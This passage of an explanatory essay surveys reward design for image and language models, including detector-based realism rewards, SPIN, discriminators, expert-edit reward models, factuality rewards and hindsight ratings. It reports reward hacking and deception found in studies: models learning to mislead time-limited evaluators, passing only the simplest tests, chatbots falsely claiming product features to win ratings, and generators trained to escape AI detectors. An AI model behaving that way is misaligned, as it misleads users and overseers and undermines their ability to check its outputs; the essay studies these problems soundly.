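The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several outputs for a prompt and makes those with a positive advantage more likely. The two detectors together count for more than matching the prompt. A picture that scores one standard deviation above average on both detectors and one below average on matching the prompt has an advantage of +1, so training still makes it more likely.

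The prompt rewriter and the generator both learned first from examples. Ye and colleagues then trained each with reinforcement learning while keeping the other fixed, starting with the rewriter. To check the results, they used two judges that were not part of the reward, a detector called Effort and OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | Effort's score for "real" (out of 100) | GPT-5's score for realism (out of 100) | GPT-5 chose it over a real photograph |
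|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |
| Detectors, with the prompt rewriter | 38.4 | 96.7 | 50.2% |

Without the rewriter, training against detectors raised the generator's score by about 17 points on both OmniAID, which was part of the reward, and Effort, which was not. The generator had therefore learned more than the quirks of the detectors it trained against. Some of the gain over the original FLUX.1-dev may come from the first stage of training, which used mostly real photographs.

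Even the full system averaged only 38 out of 100 on the detector Effort. Realism scores also vary between detectors, with pictures by OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 averaging 75.6 on Forensic-Chat and 5.7 on Effort.

GPT-5 made all the choices in the last column, so they don't show which pictures people would prefer. Reward models give a rough estimate of that. HPSv3 scored the detector-trained generator almost exactly as high as the original (13.61 against 13.58), so the extra realism didn't reduce predicted appeal. Adding the prompt rewriter lowered the score to 11.11. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 2.5 predicts that raters would choose the picture made without the rewriter about 92% of the time, although GPT-5 found the one made with it more realistic.

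### Penalizing visible flaws

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses a less demanding reward, ArtifactReward, which penalizes visible flaws but does not penalize a painting for looking like a painting.

The researchers first trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several existing rewards. An HPS reward model made its colours garish, while an object detector made its scenes simple and centred on the objects. Structural errors such as duplicated limbs still appeared with every reward, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. The researchers then paired flawless and flawed pictures made from the same prompts. HPS scored the flawless picture higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 68%.

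ArtifactReward asks a general vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. With p_yes and p_no for the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

R = 1 / (1 + e^(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75. The researchers improved only the wording of the question, using an automatic procedure that collected the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled pictures and rewrote the question to avoid them. One resulting version includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and intentionally surreal elements. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, though that figure is too high if the procedure used the same pictures.

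GPT-4o scored the generators on a separate benchmark. These are the results for the larger version of Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward made them more realistic than they were before training, but removed most of the gain in beauty. Hong and colleagues attribute the lost beauty to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o was scoring some of that exaggeration as beauty, and human raters would be needed to find out whether people like the pictures less without it.

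### Comparisons that human work always wins

Developers can also reward likeness without a ready-made detector, by treating the human answer as the winner of every comparison with the model's own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced an early version called SPIN. For a prompt x, let y be the human answer and y′ an answer from the current model, p_t. SPIN trains a new model, p, to reduce the average of

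log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = λ log[p(y|x) / p_t(y|x)] − λ log[p(y′|x) / p_t(y′|x)].

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with λ log(p / p_t) as the reward. The loss falls when the new model raises the probability of human answers more than it raises the probability of the old model's answers. The new model then writes fresh answers, and the process repeats.

Training stops when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. Then y and y′ are interchangeable, so m averages zero whatever the new model does. Because the loss is convex, any variation in m around zero raises the average loss, so keeping the old model minimizes it. Training on a reward like 0.5x has no such stopping point.

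Chen and colleagues also derive the size of each step:

p_(t+1) ∝ p_t × (p_human / p_t)^(1/λ).

Suppose human poets rhyme 30% of the time and the model 90%, and the poems are otherwise alike. With λ at 2, the model's share of rhymed poems falls to 66%, 48% and 39% over three rounds and keeps approaching 30%. With λ at 1, it reaches 30% in one round. With λ at 0.5, it drops to 2% in the first round and returns to 90% in the second. A λ this small makes the steps too large, which exaggerates the difference between human and model, much as a pigeon's peak response shifts away from the unrewarded colour.

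In the experiments, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. But the "human" answers came from dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, so the results show that the method can copy a target but reveal little about whether it makes a model's answers more like people's.

### Discriminators

Later methods use a discriminator, a model that learns to tell reference works from generated ones, and take its score as the reward. *AdaNAT* (2024) describes an early example for images, which avoided the expense of collecting human preferences. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator to repair a preference model during training. They trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore. Whenever its pictures scored higher on average than a set of reference pictures, they took this as a sign of overoptimization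 and retrained PickScore to score the references higher.

The generator ended with nearly the same PickScore as one trained in the ordinary way (22.78 against 22.82). Yet expert evaluators preferred the quality of its pictures 70% of the time, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.85 that did not show up in the original PickScore. Its pictures were still lower in quality than those of the untrained Stable Diffusion 3, although evaluators found them more attractive.

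Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with a small classifier, built on the general vision model DINO and trained to separate reference pictures from generated ones. Evaluators preferred the resulting pictures to the untrained model's on quality, match to the prompt and aesthetics (72.4% for aesthetics). This is good evidence that a generator can make pictures people like better without a reward model trained on people's choices.

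The reference pictures, however, came from another generator, Qwen-Image, which Ye and colleagues criticize for overly smooth skin, and a discriminator can make outputs only as authentic as its references.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. A critic compares an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question, and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model gets a full reward when the critic picks its answer and a partial reward for a tie, while the critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer. One task is writing poetry, and GPT-5 judges the poems both on their own and against the expert's. Since AI judges often favour AI text, a test with human readers would be more convincing.

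### Learning from experts' edits

Human and AI works usually differ in many ways, and a discriminator may rely on any of them. An expert's edit changes much less. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained the reward models in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* on such edits, about eight per AI paragraph of 150 to 400 words. In one paragraph set during a storm, the editor cut a phrase comparing the rhythm of the rain to a heartbeat. The edits to that paragraph raised its quality score from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10.

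The best reward model was fairly small and learned both to pick the edited paragraph from each pair and to predict the scores. The researchers tested it, GPT-4o and the AI detector Pangram on five sets of comparisons.

| Texts compared | Edit-trained reward model | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors and AI versions | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
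| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Published authors and human imitators | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Two AI texts, judged by LMArena users | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |

A perfect score on the first set is little evidence that the reward model can judge quality, because the labels assume that the published author wrote better, and a detector can match them just by spotting AI text. The third and fourth sets are more informative because the detector Pangram was near chance on both. The reward model must therefore have learned something besides how to spot AI. People wrote both texts in the fourth set, though the labels again assume that the published author wrote better.

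The reward model predicted LMArena votes no better than chance, which may reflect the same split between experts and general readers as in the imitation study.

To test whether the scores were useful, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to find weak phrases in a draft and rewrite them. They generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts and discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random surviving edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, so choosing the highest-scoring edit helped more than editing alone. Individual writers agreed with the reward model 55% of the time when two versions' scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

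Picking the best of 20 outputs is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 2 by Gao's formula. The researchers didn't train a generator against the reward model, so nobody knows how far optimization can raise its scores before quality falls.

The researchers also retrained the reward model with 180 human paragraphs, scoring every one by an award-winning author 10 and every one by a published student 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models 4.8 to 6.6 when prompts were brief. The researchers conclude that language models write poorly without good material to work from. But they had trained the reward model to score human writing highly, so the gap reflects both the quality of the writing and whether a human wrote it.

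### Gaming an authenticity reward

A generator can exploit a detector as it can any other reward model. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a generator writes false statements to train a detector. When the generator was rewarded only for statements the detector missed, it easily found shortcuts that raised its reward without producing good examples. To prevent this, the system filters the statements and penalizes trivial ones.

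Training against a fixed detector can also make a generator exaggerate the features that distinguish real photographs from its own pictures. Let x measure how polished a picture looks, with real photographs distributed as N(0,1) and the generator's pictures as N(2,1). The best detector gives log-odds of 2 − 2x that a picture is real. If those log-odds are the reward and the KL coefficient is 1, ideal training moves the generator's mean to 0, the average for real photographs. With a coefficient of 0.1, the mean moves to −18, which is far less polished than real photographs.

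RealGen's detectors output probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the pressure to exaggerate is weaker. Still, its prompt rewriter learned to add requests for "flaws and imperfections" and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". Counting the flaws in RealGen's pictures and in real snapshots would show whether it adds too many.

Retraining the detector on fresh outputs, as discriminator methods do, corrects an overshoot. Developers can also use detectors only to withhold reward. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, did this with detectors for garbled text and for unwanted photorealism. If z is a picture's preference reward relative to the average, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the adjusted reward is

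z − v × max(z, 0).

A faulty picture loses any positive reward, and a faultless one gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn extra reward by satisfying the detectors. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, a generator trained with this veto beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.6% when avoiding faults earned a bonus instead. Training without the detectors gave 64.2%, so the veto avoided the damage done by the bonus but didn't improve the overall result.

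Combining the weights of the versions with and without the veto worked best, at 66.0%. Among real users of the Arena leaderboard, the combined model gained 69 Elo points over the original, or a win rate of about 60%. The version without detectors had gained 57, and the difference is within the margin of error.

Any reward that treats photographs as the standard risks unwanted photorealism. One prompt asked for a picture in the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, but preference training had pushed the generator towards a photograph. Ban and colleagues therefore compared each picture with the original model's picture for the same prompt, and ignored the photorealism detector when the user wanted a photograph. RealGen's detectors would need a similar restriction, since human originals include drawings.

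### Human faults and convincing falsehoods

Rewarding likeness to human work also rewards reproducing its faults. The human originals in the earlier comparisons included hasty Reddit summaries, 52-word medical replies and some mean-spirited advice. A generator trained to match them would get worse by most people's standards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits how well SPIN can perform.

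Developers can choose better originals, but choosing them reintroduces somebody's taste. RealGen's training pictures came mainly from the real photographs in HPSv3's dataset, and an automatic aesthetic predictor had picked the high-quality ones. Expert edits avoid part of this problem because the expert can keep what is good about the AI's draft, such as its clarity.

An output can also look authentic and still be false. A detector can't distinguish a photograph of a flood from a convincing picture of a flood that never happened, and Long-CLIP checks only that the picture matches the prompt. Rewarding likeness sometimes makes answers more truthful by accident. When asked how commuters travel in Southampton, the model in the SPIN experiments at first invented percentages for cars, buses, bicycles and walking. The reference answer included a disclaimer about having no current data, and after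 one round of training the model's answer did too, without the percentages. Because the model had learned this caution by imitation, it would presumably have imitated a confident false answer just as well.

### Looking human-made and being human-made

Training against detectors makes AI content harder to identify, and RealGen's stated method is to escape detection. It also succeeded against Effort, a detector it never trained against, so other people's detectors would be less effective too. Detectors can improve in response. *UniGenDet* (2026) describes a system that develops an image generator and a detector together. This may keep the detector up to date with its own generator, but it also gives the generator a stronger detector to learn from.

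Models trained without a detector can still produce text that detectors miss. Fine-tuning on authors' books involved no detector, yet Pangram missed nearly all the results. Any method that succeeds in removing the habits of AI writing also removes the evidence that detectors rely on. ArtifactReward is less likely to cause this problem because it targets visible mistakes, and a picture without them can still contain the invisible patterns that a detector like OmniAID looks for.

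A reward model that sees only the text or picture can't reward a work for being human-made. Only a record of origin can establish that, such as a writer's dated drafts or a file that the camera signed when it took the picture. Checking for such a record would be useless as a training reward, because every output of a generator would fail. But with these records, developers could improve the look of AI work and readers could still find out who made it.

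## Rewarding truth and later outcomes

An answer can resemble human work and still be false, and raters can approve a false answer when they lack the time or information to check it. Rewarding truth requires a way to check the answer itself, or to ask people again once they know how things turned out.

### When approval and correctness separate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether preference training makes wrong answers harder for people to reject. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

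| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of such answers | +6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
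| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In the second, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

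A later test casts doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the generator had received only about the first 482 tokens of each story during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the story, so it could reward correct answers only by how convincing the argument sounded.

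Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had left it at about 50%. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team told them the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators often have limited information too. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

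The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, so approval can diverge from correctness. The dispute is about how often ordinary preference training causes this. The corrected run also suggests that a reward model trained on people's preferences can score true answers higher if it is given the relevant facts.

### When admitting ignorance beats guessing

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without relying on raters' approval. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code on a set of tests. It rewards the model only if the answer or code passes, so a longer or friendlier response earns no extra reward.

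Such a check covers only what it tests. Wen's programming reward was an automatic check. Models learned to pass the two simplest tests for each problem but were hardly more likely to pass the full set, which averaged 34 tests. The OLMo 3 results showed that checked rewards don't necessarily reduce flattery either.

Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a model +1 for a correct answer to a factual question, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know".

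Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. On average, a guess earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know" only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. A guess with a 30% chance earns −0.4 on average, and one with an 80% chance earns 0.6. If "I don't know" earned −1, as a wrong answer does, even a guess with a 1% chance would score better on average.

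With a KL coefficient of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of guessing on the 30% questions by e^(−4), or about 0.018. A model that guessed on 90% of these questions before training would guess on about 14% of them afterward.

If the reward for admitting ignorance is *a* instead of 0, guessing has the higher expected reward when the probability *p* of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could consult retrieved web pages.

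| Reward for "I don't know" | Guessing pays when p is above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The researchers prefer the neutral reward because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. But that measure, like the neutral reward, counts "I don't know" as zero. If "I don't know" counts as half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does better (51.6 points against 49.2). The right value presumably depends on the use, and would differ between a doctor's assistant and a pub quiz app.

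The quality of the checker matters as much as the reward rule. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked the answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and almost none right, and answered "I don't know" to the rest. This is probably because a rigid checker rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If it rejects half of them, a model that is right 80% of the time gets credit only 40% of the time, and its average reward for answering is −0.2, so it does better by saying "I don't know".

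### Checking longer answers against sources

A language model can check a biography or an explanation by splitting it into claims and comparing each one with pages found on the web. If the reward is only the share of claims that are supported, an answer with a single supported claim gets a perfect score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that this reward made answers shorter and less detailed.

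Adding a reward for detail created another loophole. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers settled on a reward with three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μQ.

Here T is the number of claims and F the number that the sources support. Q is 1 if a language model acting as judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and general quality count. Across six tests, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported facts. The third term is included because true claims alone don't make a useful answer, but it brings a kind of appeal back into the reward, along with any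 biases the judge has.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward reduced the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3% and lowered the trained model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, by 1.4%. Training on a graded factuality score instead lowered that score by 22.8%.

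Under this rule, "I don't know" earns the full reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing, while a guess earns only p on average. If only the reward mattered, the model should say "I don't know" whenever it had any doubt. The KL penalty discourages this, and the researchers also stopped training if the model's score on any general test fell by more than 10%. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess, it was about as accurate as before training, so it had become more cautious without losing much knowledge.

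The check also misses false claims that the retrieved pages don't cover. An invented detail about an obscure person passes if no page contradicts it. Requiring support for every claim catches such details, but it also penalizes true claims that the search fails to confirm.

An answer can also mislead by leaving out relevant facts, even if every claim in it is true. Suppose five facts matter to someone considering a drug, three benefits and two risks. An answer that gives only the benefits is 100% accurate but covers 60% of the relevant facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for both accuracy and coverage. The ideal version needs a complete list of relevant facts, which nobody has, so the method relies on verified facts that the starting model can express. A risk that the starting model never mentions would therefore not count as missing. A simple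 count of facts also gives a fatal side effect the same weight as a minor benefit.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

Some answers can't be judged until the user has acted on them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and must choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features.

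In ordinary preference training, a rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a product has a feature. In the researchers' method, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome before the rater judges the conversation. The raters during training were simulated too, by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The researchers scored how well the customer did. A purchase without the required feature scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one set of simulations, training on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average outcome score of −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the outcome score to 0.18.

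They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

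The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost the same. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random user of the first chatbot would give a higher immediate rating than a random user of the second about 51% of the time. For ratings given after the outcome, this falls to about 29%, a reward gap of 0.90 in favour of the chatbot trained with hindsight. A reward model trained on the immediate ratings would therefore score the honest chatbot about the same as the other.

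Participants didn't spend their own money, and the experimenters gave them their requirements. The ten scenarios also had clear right and wrong purchases, unlike most personal advice.

### Errors in the simulated future

A simulator can be wrong fairly often and still discourage false promises, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose it gives the wrong outcome 20% of the time. A suitable product then appears satisfactory in 80% of simulations and an unsuitable one in 20%. The difference is smaller than with a perfect simulator, but the suitable product still appears satisfactory more often, and the chatbot can't change that difference by raising the customer's hopes.

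Liang and colleagues also tried a much weaker simulator, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot itself, and the average outcome fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. A simulator that consistently made the same error would be more harmful. If it always predicted that a useless supplement works, training would teach the chatbot to recommend the supplement. Simulating the effects of a career change or a quarrel is also much harder than looking up product features in a table.

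Hindsight may also cover only the option the user chose. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. By the study's formula, this purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer would learn only that the racks adjust and would have no reason to complain. The researchers also ran simulations that gave the rater full information about the outcome, which would reveal this kind of omission.

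### Considered judgements and later ones

Developers could also collect slower judgements from real people. For questions whose evidence already exists, they could ask for a considered judgement from someone with the time and information to check the answer, like the readers without a time limit who settled the correct answers to Wen's story questions. If the value of advice depends on later events, developers could wait and ask someone who has experienced the result.

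Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much an early judgement can miss. If a user gives each month 10% less weight than the month before, a judgement after 12 months leaves out 0.9¹², or 28%, of the total weight. After three months it leaves out 73%. Waiting longer reduces this error, but it delays training and lets more unrelated events affect the result.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight, which is a step toward rewarding later outcomes. But satisfaction can stay high after bad advice if the user never sees the alternative. Somebody who ends a friendship because a chatbot took their side won't find out how an apology would have gone. Having informed outsiders review a sample of the advice could catch some of these cases.

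### Scoring answers without a truth label

Peer prediction is a method for cases where nobody knows the correct answer. It gives an answer a higher score if it helps predict what others answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. One model supplies an answer A, another supplies an answer B, and a third, called the expert, estimates the probability of B with and without seeing A. The score for A is

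log P(B given A) − log P(B).

If seeing A raises the expert's probability for B from 20% to 60%, A scores log 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, A scores −0.69. Under the method's assumptions, a model can't expect to gain by lying when all the others are honest. Repeating the obvious scores little, since raising a probability from 90% to 92% adds only 0.02.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Further training on pairs ranked by peer prediction recovered most of the lost accuracy, an impressive result given that the expert model used for the ranking had only 135 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge worked less well. However, three of the four models that supplied the answers were honest.

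When at least two of the four models were deceptive, one expert scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones. A smaller expert did better. Peer prediction rewards answers for sharing information with other answers, and a shared falsehood can also provide such information. If all the models have learned the same popular misconception, the method has no independent source to correct it.

The usefulness of peer prediction also varies by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. One test of resistance to deception used the question-answering model from Wen's study, so Chandna's criticisms are relevant to how natural that model's deception was. Carroll co-wrote both the criticism and the peer prediction study.

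### Keeping appeal where enjoyment is the purpose

A poem can't be labelled true or false. A program can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines and the right rhymes, but rewarding this would favour the regular form that ChatGPT already overuses. Researchers could use peer prediction to find which judgements of poems correlate, but if most readers like rhyme, their shared taste would look like information about quality.

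Jokes and light stories are meant largely to be enjoyed, so appeal belongs in their reward. A reader who laughs at a limerick has enjoyed it even if a critic finds it banal, whereas a television buyer can be wrong about whether the screen has 8K resolution. If the reward excluded appeal, training would do little to favor funny limericks over dull ones.

Some requests have two purposes. A bedtime story about a real astronaut, for example, should be fun but contain no made-up missions. A developer could check the claims about her career and withhold reward if any fail, as Ban and colleagues did with faults in pictures. If the claims pass, the reward would depend on how much readers enjoyed the story.

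Later judgements could also correct appeal without replacing it. Take the vivid stories again, with an immediate reward of 0.5x for vividness x. Suppose that readers asked a week later have tired of the most vivid ones, so that their ratings give 0.5x − 0.1x². If the later ratings have weight w, the combined reward is

0.5x − 0.1wx².

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, ideal training puts the mean of x at 5/(1 + 2w). Immediate ratings alone give a mean of 5, equal weights give 2.5, and later ratings alone give about 1.7. The stories remain more vivid than the average human original in every case, because readers still like vividness a week later. These numbers are invented, and Liang's experiments covered only shopping, restaurants and courses. Researchers would have to collect both immediate and later ratings from the same readers to find the real curve for stories.
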